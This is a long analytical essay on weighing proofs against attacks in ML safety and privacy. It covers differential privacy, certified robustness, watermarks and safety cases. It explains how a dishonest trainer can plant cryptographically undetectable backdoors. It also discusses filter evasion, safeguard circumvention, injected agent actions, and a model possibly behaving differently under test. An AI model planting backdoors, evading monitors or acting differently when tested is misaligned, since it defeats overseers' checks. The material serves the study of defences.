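Theorems can show that failures exist even when no test finds any. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

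One of their theorems applies when the bank can submit applications to the classifier but cannot look inside it. The company can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. The altered details contain a signature that only the holder of the key can produce, and a valid signature changes the decision. Assuming nobody can forge signatures, no test with realistic computing power will find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original give different decisions.

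Another theorem applies when the bank can inspect the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, but not the transformers behind today's language models. The company trains the model by the agreed method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the numbers that should have been random. To detect this, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

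The bank could accurately measure how the model performs in ordinary use by testing it on 10,000 ordinary applications. Applications that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare among real ones, or the bank could detect the backdoor. The company can easily produce one every time it tries because it has the key, but finding one without the key is practically impossible. The theorems show what a malicious trainer can do, but they give no reason to think that an honestly trained model contains such a backdoor.

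Goldwasser and colleagues also describe their result as an obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can produce indistinguishable ones in which every input has an adversarial example. A fast, sound verifier cannot certify the dishonest networks, so it can certify almost none of the honest ones. Conversely, if such a verifier can certify many pictures for networks trained by a certain method, as it can after training with interval bounds, then no undetectable backdoor for that method can work on every picture within the certified region.

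The bank can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Training the classifier a little further is not enough, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application works if the bank knows how large the company's changes can be, but a company that knows about the noise can prepare larger changes. The bank could also demand proof that the company followed the training method and used random numbers from a trustworthy source. This works against a company that only supplies computing power, but is much harder to apply to one that also designs the training.

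### What the filtering theorems leave open

Amer and colleagues prove that every filter errs on infinitely many outputs if the rule it enforces is undecidable and the model can produce any finite string. The theorem does not assume a dishonest trainer. More encouragingly, they prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any tolerance, however small, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below that tolerance.

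Suppose again that each possible output is half as likely as the one before. Someone examines the 20 most likely outputs and approves the permitted ones, and the filter blocks everything else. No forbidden output gets through, and the filter wrongly blocks a permitted one at most about once in a million uses. This method is still impractical for developers, because no algorithm can examine the outputs for every undecidable rule, and a real model has far too many likely outputs for people to check.

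Amer and colleagues describe two related results that do not depend on undecidability. Ball and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, a perfect filter may exist but take too long to run. Glukhov and colleagues showed that filtering can fail even for outputs of limited length, if the recipient can decode a harmful message from text that looks harmless. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar result, that verifying a model is aligned on every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Particular systems may still be easy to verify.

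None of these theorems specifies how many ordinary uses will go wrong or how long an attacker will have to search. The watermark theorem comes closer, because its proof describes an attack, but nobody knows how many steps that attack needs for long texts. Measurements can show that attacks have become harder, which the theorems do not. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute could get round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

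Developers can also avoid the impossibility theorem by monitoring a program's actions instead of predicting them from its text. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete a patient's file, but a monitor that sees every action before it happens can stop the deletion. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if the harmful actions are on a fixed list and it can observe and stop all of them. It provides no such guarantee when the harm lies in the meaning of a message.

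### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testing on the scale of real use is usually impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question it refuses in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. They then project how high that probability will be for the worst question in a much larger set.

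Let p(n) be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of n questions. They assume that −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The following numbers are invented to show how the method works:

| Questions | −ln p(n) | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | About 2% |
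| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | About 14% |

Testers who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 questions would probably include one that often gets a harmful answer. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten questions with the highest probabilities of a harmful answer.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by forecasting the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast this probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of concentrating on the worst, gave forecasts that were too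 low 72% of the time. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would get such an answer in more than half of attempts.

Questions less dangerous than the worst one also add to the risk. If ten million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give about ten harmful answers. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all questions, which requires estimates for typical questions as well as extreme ones.

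A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but the 3/n rule cannot identify which questions are becoming dangerous or forecast how the worst case grows. Forecasting that growth requires an extra assumption about the shape of the trend, and the ten highest probabilities may be too few to reveal that shape. The experiments checked the assumption only for sets of questions up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas widely used models answer billions of questions.

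The method also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. Developers can make the first assumption more plausible by using questions from a small trial release, but they cannot stop attackers from adapting. If a model behaves differently under test, the probabilities that testers measure, and any trend they fit to them, may apply only to tests.

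## Which evidence should decide

A developer who has both a proof and attack results must decide how far to rely on each. Some researchers give priority to proofs and others to attacks. A third group starts from the decision and asks how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

### The case for proofs

A failed attack shows only that the people who tried it could not make it work. Szyller (2026) argues in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* that auditors who rely on attacks assume they are the best attackers, although future attackers will be better. Differential privacy doesn't need this assumption because its bound covers every attacker. Cryptographers similarly trust a scheme because breaking it would require solving a problem that nobody has solved. Szyller adds that even cryptography needs audits and checks of the code.

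Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the argument to powerful AI systems. They want such systems to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they doubt that testing alone can show this. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed alternative has three components:

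- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports combining theory with measurement, since engineers also measure how strong their steel is.

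Szyller also defends weak bounds, arguing that a large known leakage is better than an unlimited one. That is true only if the bound is low enough to affect a decision. If a hospital knows only that ε = 8, it has little more information than it would with no bound.

### The case for attacks

An attack tests the running system, including premises nobody thought to write down. An auditor can discover that a training program leaks too much without knowing which line of code is wrong. Proofs can also require more computation than attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences against adversarial examples as often impractical for this reason.

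In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even with a proof about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking whether it would. The talk also points out that verification tools are far from able to handle large models, and that proofs that treat floating-point numbers as exact do not describe real networks. The false robustness certificates caused by rounding confirm the last point.

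Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

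Harm outside the system is even harder for a proof to cover. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that a programmer can prove that a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But proving that its ordinary-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a description of all the software the machine might contact.

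### Replies from both sides

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything it predicts is true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Developers can also monitor the running system and switch to a simpler backup if its behaviour departs from the model. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit.

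Omohundro, who worked on the 2024 proposal, suggests in a comment on the same essay that developers put a simple program, a "gatekeeper", between an AI system and the world. The system must supply a proof with each action it proposes, and the gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof is valid. For example, a DNA-synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper would only have to check the list, not prove that a sequence is harmless, which is far beyond current biology.

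A monitor is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. Another commenter is therefore mistaken to call monitors pointless in that case, but also makes an objection that is harder to answer. Advocates, the commenter says, talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about present-day AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety and does not recommend the approach for chatbots, so most of the evidence about a chatbot's safety has to come from attacks.

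The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that developers can argue for a system's safety with empirical evidence, theory or both, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be used alongside other methods.

### Starting from the decision

Developers usually choose ε and then work out which attacks it permits. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) instead starts with the highest attack success the developer will accept and calculates how much noise is needed to guarantee that limit. This takes less noise than the standard method for the same risk, and the limit is still proven.

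The developer has to choose the measure of an attack's success carefully. Suppose the hospital limits an attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, to ten percentage points. That permits an attack with rates of 55% and 45%, which is nearly useless, but also one with rates of 10% and 0%, which identifies a tenth of the patients with certainty. Limiting the two error rates themselves avoids this problem.

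Even a small δ can be similarly dangerous, because a program could satisfy the definition and still publish each record with probability δ. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.001, it would expose about ten of them. For programs that could fail this way, the paper therefore recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records.

Attacks can help a developer decide how much risk to accept. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends differential privacy partly because researchers can use attacks to turn a value of ε into an estimate of current risk. A better attack can raise that estimate without changing the formal bound. How much this matters depends on whether the developer could still respond.

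### A rule for each kind of disagreement

The table gives a rule for each of four situations.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Someone reproduces an attack that beats the bound and appears to satisfy every premise | Withdraw the certificate until someone finds the cause |
| An attack succeeds outside the premises or the threat model | Keep the certificate but claim less from it |
| The bound is loose and strong attacks find little | Ask whether anyone can undo the release and how long the secret must last |
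| There is no bound and attacks fail | Date the claim and test again |

The developer should withdraw the certificate rather than replace the claimed ε with the measured one, because a measured ε is only a lower bound. Nobody knew what the program with a claimed ε of 0.21 guaranteed until someone found the faulty division in it. Once the cause is known, the repair can be small, as it can be for a certifier that ignores rounding.

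The attack has to be reproducible because auditors also make mistakes, some of which overstate the leakage. A developer who has not yet released the model should wait for a second audit before releasing it.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack contradicts a certificate. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* describes a dispute about a model released with a differential privacy guarantee. In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tried a new way of prompting and reported that the model reproduced 7.6% of 15,000 targeted texts exactly and 12.6% approximately. These figures need not contradict a bound that covers one training sequence at a time, because some of the texts may occur many times in the training data, and a model might predict others without having seen them. Comparing the model with one trained without the texts would help show whether the attack contradicts the guarantee.

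Under the proposal, publishers would declare, when they release a model, which tests could refute their privacy claim. Outside auditors would run those tests and sign the results. The publisher could not later dismiss the tests as the wrong ones, because it chose them. A publisher could still choose tests that the model was sure to pass, so successful attacks of other kinds would also have to count against the claim.

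Narrowing a safety claim after an attack can become an excuse for ignoring the harm. If an employee copies a hospital's training records, a theorem about people who query the model is still true, but patients have lost the protection they cared about. If the hospital released the model because of the broader claim, it needs to decide again whether the narrower one is enough.

When a bound permits much more leakage than attacks have found, the history of privacy audits is a reason not to assume that attacks will stay that weak. *Beyond Membership* recounts that Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap between measured and permitted leakage in 2019, in the first audit of models trained with DP-SGD. By 2021, other researchers had closed the gap by giving the attacker more power and using a worst-case dataset. Attacks that assume a less powerful attacker may improve too. Such improvements matter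 more when data stays sensitive for longer. Next month's delivery schedule will soon stop being sensitive, but an inherited disease can matter to a patient and the patient's children for decades. Keeping a model on a server makes its release only partly reversible, because the company can shut the model down but cannot take back the answers it has already given.

Without a bound, nobody can calculate when a safety claim will expire, because attacks improve irregularly. A developer can instead name the attackers, their budget and the date of the test, and repeat the test whenever a stronger attack or attacking model appears. This works only if the developer can act on the new result. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies after learning that the claim has expired.

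### What official guidance asks for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on differential privacy, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It arranges what an evaluator should check in a pyramid and lists common "privacy hazards". The December 2023 draft by Near and Darais explains the pyramid. The top contains ε and the unit of privacy (what the guarantee protects, such as one record or everything about one person). The next layers down are the algorithms and their correctness, then security and side channels, and finally the threat model and the decision to collect the data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so an evaluator has to examine them all.

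According to the draft, a guarantee becomes meaningless if any of its assumptions about whom to trust fails. Some failures are easy to overlook. For example, an analyst could write a query that divides by zero only if a certain person is in the database. The error message would then reveal that the person is there, however much noise is added to the answers.

Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. This is sensible but not sufficient, because auditors later found 13 violations in 12 privacy libraries. The draft also proposes that a future standard include audits of the code and empirical tests of the privacy it provides. The proof would still set the limit, and auditors would check whether it applied to the system. NIST quotes Gary Howarth, who worked on the guidelines, as saying that there is "no simple answer" to how much privacy to require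 and that people must decide each time.

Rules for frontier models rely much more on testing. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not require a proof of safety. The Act also requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring or medicine. Szyller complains that the best evidence available for these assessments is often that someone ran a few attacks and nothing went wrong, which reduces them to box-ticking.

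Where nobody knows how to produce a formal proof of safety, regulators can still demand better reports of attacks. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends that privacy auditors define the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, run several types of attack, and repeat the tests across different settings and model designs. It presents such audits as a check on formal guarantees, not a replacement. For a frontier model without a guarantee, a regulator could at least learn from the same details which attackers the developer had considered and when the tests needed repeating.

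### Releasing weights trained on medical records

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the weights of a model trained on 10,000 patients. If all the patients attended an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis. The hospital cannot recall the weights, and the patients may need their diagnoses kept secret for life. The decision should therefore rest on the proven bound.

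The draft NIST guidelines say that ε of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases, while the effect of larger values is less clear. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the patients who are not in the data can detect at most about 2.7% of those who are. The hospital must also check that this limit applies to each patient and not just each record, because a patient may have several records.

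Suppose the hospital can prove only ε = 8, but strong attacks on the finished model find an ε of about 1. The hospital should first calculate the full trade-off curve, which may give a much better limit. If that limit is still too weak, the low measurement does not justify publishing the model, because a better attack could appear after the weights are released. The hospital could instead run the model on its own server, restrict who may query it, and shut it down if a new attack appears.

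Before publishing, the hospital should still audit the training program with the strongest attacker that the proof covers, and stop the release if the measured privacy loss exceeds the claimed ε. An audit that finds no violation removes one reason to doubt the proof, but it doesn't show that the proof is correct.

This approach can make the model less accurate. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* cites guidelines that predict a large loss of usefulness in large models at ε ≤ 1, perhaps large enough to make private training infeasible. If the model is too inaccurate to help doctors, the hospital should not publish it, and other hospitals will have to do without the weights.

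### Choosing between a robust and a certifiable classifier

The choice is different for the two CIFAR-10 networks in the AD-CERT experiments. The teacher classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly and the student 53.69%, but only the student has a useful certified accuracy, 35.84%.

In the worst case for the teacher, a future attack defeats it on every picture an attacker alters. If attackers alter 100 of every 1,000 pictures, the teacher still gets about 662 right, all of them unaltered. The student gets about 483 unaltered pictures right and is guaranteed to get about 36 of the altered ones right, for a total of 519. The student's guaranteed total exceeds the teacher's only when attackers alter more than about 36% of the pictures.

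Mistakes under attack may be more harmful than ordinary ones. Suppose attackers alter 1% of 10,000 pictures. The student makes about 1,966 more mistakes than the teacher on clean pictures, and its certificates prevent about 36 mistakes on altered ones. Even in the teacher's worst case, choosing the student for its certificates makes sense only if a mistake under attack is at least 55 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

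Most users of these two networks should therefore choose the teacher, especially if they run it on their own server and can replace it when a better attack appears. The student is a better choice for a device that nobody can update, if attacks are frequent or very harmful. A filter for banned pictures might be attacked often enough to justify using the student, but people trying to evade it can crop or redraw a picture, and the certificates do not cover those changes.

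Anyone who chooses the student should not relax other security measures because of its certificates. Cullen and colleagues point out that a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label could certify all of them. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, so attackers can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

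### Relying on a watermark as evidence of authorship

A university that finds a watermark in an essay needs to know how often the detector flags innocent students. The theoretical rate for the green-list watermark is unreliable for ordinary writing, so the university should measure the rate on essays its students are known to have written without a chatbot.

In the earlier example, the detector catches 689 of 1,000 chatbot essays, and the other 9,000 essays are honest. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the detector also flags 90 honest students, so about one accusation in nine is wrong. If the university tests 3,000 honest essays and gets no false alarms, it can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. It would then expect at most about nine false accusations, or just over 1% of all accusations.

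Even then, a watermark is evidence about the text, not about how the student used the chatbot. The student may have had permission, or someone else may have forged the mark. Expelling an innocent student does harm that is hard to undo, so the university should treat a positive result as a reason to look at drafts and talk to the student. A company that uses the same detector to keep AI-generated text out of its training data can act on the result alone, since wrongly discarding an essay does almost no harm.

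Because watermarks can be missing for many reasons, a student accused on other grounds cannot prove their innocence with a negative result.

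## Combining proofs and attacks in a safety case

A developer preparing to release a frontier model usually has many test results, perhaps one or two theorems, and some unchecked assumptions. A safety case combines these into one structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so that others can look for the argument's weakest step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other safety-critical industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted it later, and since 2024 researchers have tried to apply it to frontier AI.

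### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A small part of the hospital's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim.** People who query the model can learn almost nothing about whether a given patient's record was in the training data.
- **Argument.** The training program is differentially private, and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one record.
- **Evidence.** The hospital has a proof, the source code and the results of an audit.
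- **Defeater.** The program shuffles the records, but the proof assumes Poisson sampling.

The hospital can answer the defeater by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the program, or by claiming less. It can also accept the remaining doubt and record why.

A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. One published template for frontier models includes the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, with no argument in between. A reader can't tell from a test result alone why it should apply to attacks nobody has seen yet.

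Developers are poorly placed to find defeaters in their own work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend giving outsiders the explicit task of finding flaws, then ranking each defeater by how likely it is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

### Where a theorem fits

A theorem supports a single step of the argument, from "the premises are true" to "the harm is at most b". If software such as Lean has checked the proof, little doubt remains about that step. Each premise still needs its own argument and evidence, and much of that evidence comes from attacks. An auditor who plants a canary, for example, is mainly testing whether the running program is the one in the theorem.

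*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this separation to the software around a language model. Lean checks calculations on the model's outputs, and each certificate states the assumptions it depends on. One certificate covers document search, where a program turns a query into a list of numbers and returns documents with similar lists. The certificate proves a limit on how much rewording a query can change its numbers. This is useful only if edits that preserve the meaning change the numbers less than edits that alter it. Koomullil found that this held for only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. The proof was correct in both cases, so a developer would need measurements to know where to rely on the certificate.

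Attacks can also reveal what a specification leaves out. Another of Koomullil's certificates checks an AI agent's actions against written conditions before allowing them. In a test, it blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, which was more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns but short of the 95% target. The log of the actions that got through showed which conditions needed extending.

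### What doubt about the premises costs

Suppose the hospital has proved that an attacker has at most a 0.001 probability of obtaining a given patient's record, provided the premises hold. The hospital is 95% sure that they do. If they don't, it estimates the probability at 0.3. The total risk is then at most

*0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.00095 + 0.015 ≈ 0.016.*

About 94% of this risk comes from doubt about the premises, and only 6% from the harm that the proof allows.

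Suppose the hospital passes an audit that catches 80% of broken programs and never fails a sound one. Of 1,000 programs like the hospital's, 950 would be sound and 50 broken. The audit would catch 40 of the broken ones, so 10 of the 960 programs that passed would be broken. The probability that a premise is false falls from 5% to about 1%, and the total risk falls to about 0.004.

The table shows how the risk changes with the hospital's evidence and assumptions.

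| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Proof only | 0.0160 |
| Proof only, with a bound ten times tighter | 0.0151 |
| Proof and passed audit | 0.0041 |
| Proof and passed audit, with a bound ten times tighter | 0.0032 |
| Proof and passed audit, but the audit catches only half of broken programs | 0.0087 |
| Proof and passed audit, but the premises were only 80% likely beforehand | 0.0152 |

Tightening the bound usually means adding noise, which makes the model less accurate. Before the audit, a bound ten times tighter would reduce the risk by only about 5%, so the hospital should check its program first.

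Only the 0.001 comes from mathematics. The hospital could base the 95% on how often auditors find faults in similar programs. That record is discouraging. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 privacy libraries, although some were minor and no single program uses every faulty function. The hospital could estimate the audit's 80% by planting known faults in copies of the program and counting how many the auditors catch. This estimate will be too high if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. For instance, an audit that puts its canary in every batch may catch every noise error and still miss a sampling error. The 0.3 could come from attacking models trained without protection, but an attack gives only a lower bound, so the true figure may be higher.

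The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A risk of 0.004 for each of 10,000 patients means about 40 exposed records on average, but a broken program endangers everyone at once, so the hospital faces about a 1% chance of exposing some 3,000 patients. A hospital that could survive 40 complaints might not survive an exposure of that size.

### Proof and testing as two legs of an argument

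Engineers call an argument multi-legged if it supports one claim with several separate lines of reasoning. A UK defence standard suggested using a proof for one leg and statistical testing for another. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this approach to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. If a mistake undermines one leg, the other may still hold.

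Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second leg helps. In their example, the claim to be supported is that a safety system fails fewer than one in 1,000 times when people need it. In one leg, engineers prove that the program meets its specification. In the other, testers run it 4,602 times without seeing a failure. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether a result is correct. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that any program passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that no test reveals a failure if the oracle is wrong.

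The table gives two of their examples. "Doubt" is the probability that the claim is false even though the proof, the tests or both succeeded.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is right | 65% | 80% |
| Oracle is right | 50% | 80% |
| Both are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both would be wrong if the mistakes were independent | 17.5% | 4% |
| Doubt after the proof alone | 0.12 | 0.12 |
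| Doubt after the tests alone | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| Doubt after both | 0.045 | 0.062 |

In example A, the second leg removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts would suggest a much larger reduction, to 0.014. Example A is also unusually favourable, because the two mistakes coincide less often than they would by chance. In example B they coincide more often, as seems likely when the same people write the specification and the tests. Adding the proof to the tests then reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062. The examples also differ in some other assumptions, so how often the mistakes coincide may not explain the whole difference.

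Another of their calculations isolates the effect of a shared mistake. In it, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the verification process never makes an error when the specification is right. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests will probably expose the problem, and the doubt remaining after both legs is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as large.

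The hospital could make such a mistake by treating each visit as a separate record. Its proof would bound what the model reveals about one visit, and its auditor would plant one visit and measure the leakage. Both results could be correct, but a patient with 20 visits would have a guarantee of 20ε instead of ε, and neither the proof nor the audit would show this.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 broken programs in the earlier calculation have a fault of this kind, and the audit catches 80% of the other 30. Then 26 broken programs pass, and the risk after the audit is about 0.009 instead of 0.004. Repeating the audit until it caught all 30 would lower the risk only to about 0.007. The hospital would do better to ask someone who has not read the proof what patients would object to, and to have that person design a separate test.

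### When good news lowers confidence

A successful proof can make a reasonable person less confident. In one example from Littlewood and Wright, an assessor starts out 80.0% sure that the program meets the one-in-1,000 target. After 10,006 tests without a failure, the assessor is 99.96% sure. When the engineers then prove the program correct, the assessor's confidence falls to 96.7%.

The assessor in this example thinks the program has only about a 1% chance of being faultless, even if the specification is correct, though any fault is probably tiny. A faulty program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, but any program would pass against a wrong one. The successful proof therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the clean tests are much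 weaker evidence.

Long runs of clean tests can have the same effect even without a proof. In another example, confidence fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because a broken oracle had become a plausible explanation for the lack of failures. Littlewood and Wright found these examples by computer search. They concede that some of the beliefs involved may be unrealistic, and they don't know how often real experts would hold such beliefs.

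Privacy auditors can face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a program has a claimed ε of 8, and the auditor can plant canary gradients and watch every step. Audits this powerful normally find a lower bound of 5 or more. If this one finds zero, the program may be unusually private, but more likely the canary never entered training. The auditor can check by running the same audit on a copy of the program without noise, where the canary should be easy to detect.

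### Software that may be perfect

Clean tests can't backfire in this way if the claim is that a program never fails. A perfect program passes every test, so, as Littlewood and Wright show,

*Pr[perfect | passes] = Pr[perfect] / Pr[passes] ≥ Pr[perfect].*

In their model, clean tests also never reduce confidence in perfection when someone adds them to a successful proof.

In 2012, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby used the idea of possible perfection to combine two safeguards. Suppose a chatbot knows a password. A trained filter misses 1% of the responses that would reveal it. A simple second program also checks each response for the password, and its developer is 95% sure that it is perfect for this job. The probability that a revealing response gets past both is then at most

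*0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.*

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple program is perfect doesn't depend on which response arrives. If the program is imperfect, the formula uses the worst case, in which the program misses everything the filter misses. The developer couldn't multiply the miss rates of two trained filters this way, because both might miss the same difficult responses.

The rule requires known values for both probabilities, and it works best against random events. An attacker can keep trying until a response gets past the filter, which raises the 0.01 probability to nearly 1. There is then a 5% chance that the second program fails too.

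### Many claims that must all be true

A real safety case has far more than two legs or a handful of premises. Barrett and colleagues examined this problem using Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires the argument to be logically valid, people to search actively for defeaters, and the developer to justify any remaining doubts. The method recommends attaching probabilities to the claims only after these requirements are met. It offers two simple ways to combine them: multiplying the probabilities, which is correct if the claims are independent, or adding up the doubts, which gives a safe upper limit on the total doubt even if they are not.

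Barrett and colleagues applied both to a fragment of a safety case that a model cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.952. With 50 components, the requirement would be about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future, and expect the problem to be worse for a complete case.

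Separate arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it, although calculations by Littlewood and Wright give reason to expect a modest gain. A developer could also put the probability into the claim itself. "The model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support. A developer can be more confident in the weaker claim that the probability of losses above a stated amount is at most 1%.

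To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts who give probabilities. Others can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, but repeating it does not make the answers accurate, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

### A case for protecting training records

Suppose a company wants to sell a medical chatbot. It starts with a frontier model trained on public web text and fine-tunes it with DP-SGD on messages that 100,000 patients exchanged with their doctors. The chatbot will run on the company's own servers. The company wants to claim that nobody will extract a patient's private details from the chatbot in the next 12 months.

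No theorem covers the whole of this claim, because the company has a proof for the fine-tuning but none for the web text. It therefore makes two narrower claims:

1. **Fine-tuning messages.** Including a patient's messages makes any outcome at most e times as likely (ε = 1), apart from δ = one in a billion.
2. **Web text.** Named testers with a stated budget could extract private details from the web text in no more than a stated share of attempts, as of a stated date.

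Suppose a patient's random ten-digit insurance number appears only in that patient's own messages, and an attacker makes a million attempts to get it from the chatbot. A model that never saw the number would produce it in one of those attempts with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. For a model trained on the messages, the theorem limits the probability to about 2.7 in 10,000. This limit covers all the attempts together, because questioning a model cannot reveal more than it learned in training.

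The proof depends on the claims in the table. Each one has its own evidence and at least one plausible defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| All of a patient's messages count as one record | A search for shared names, numbers and near-copies | A copy of the patient's letter is in a relative's file |
| The program limits each patient's influence and adds enough fresh noise | Runs on neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and an audit with planted gradients | The audit's lower bound on ε exceeds 1 |
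| The program samples patients as the proof assumes | A review of the data loader and its logs | Every patient appears exactly once per epoch |
| The stated ε covers every use of the messages | Records of who used the data, and for what | Engineers tried 50 settings on the same messages and counted only the last run |
| The chatbot uses the model that the proof covers | A comparison of the weights with a fingerprint taken after training | Someone later trained the model on raw conversations |
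| Messages can reach users only through the model | Attacks on the whole service | The chatbot looks up old messages when it answers |

The planted-gradient audit is weaker evidence than it may appear. Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated an audit of this kind at a claimed ε of 1 and found a valid lower bound on ε of only 0.04. An audit this weak would catch a program that had left out nearly all its noise, but not one with a true ε of 1.5. The company should therefore also audit the same code at larger values of ε, where the audit is more sensitive, and compare the inputs to the noise functions directly.

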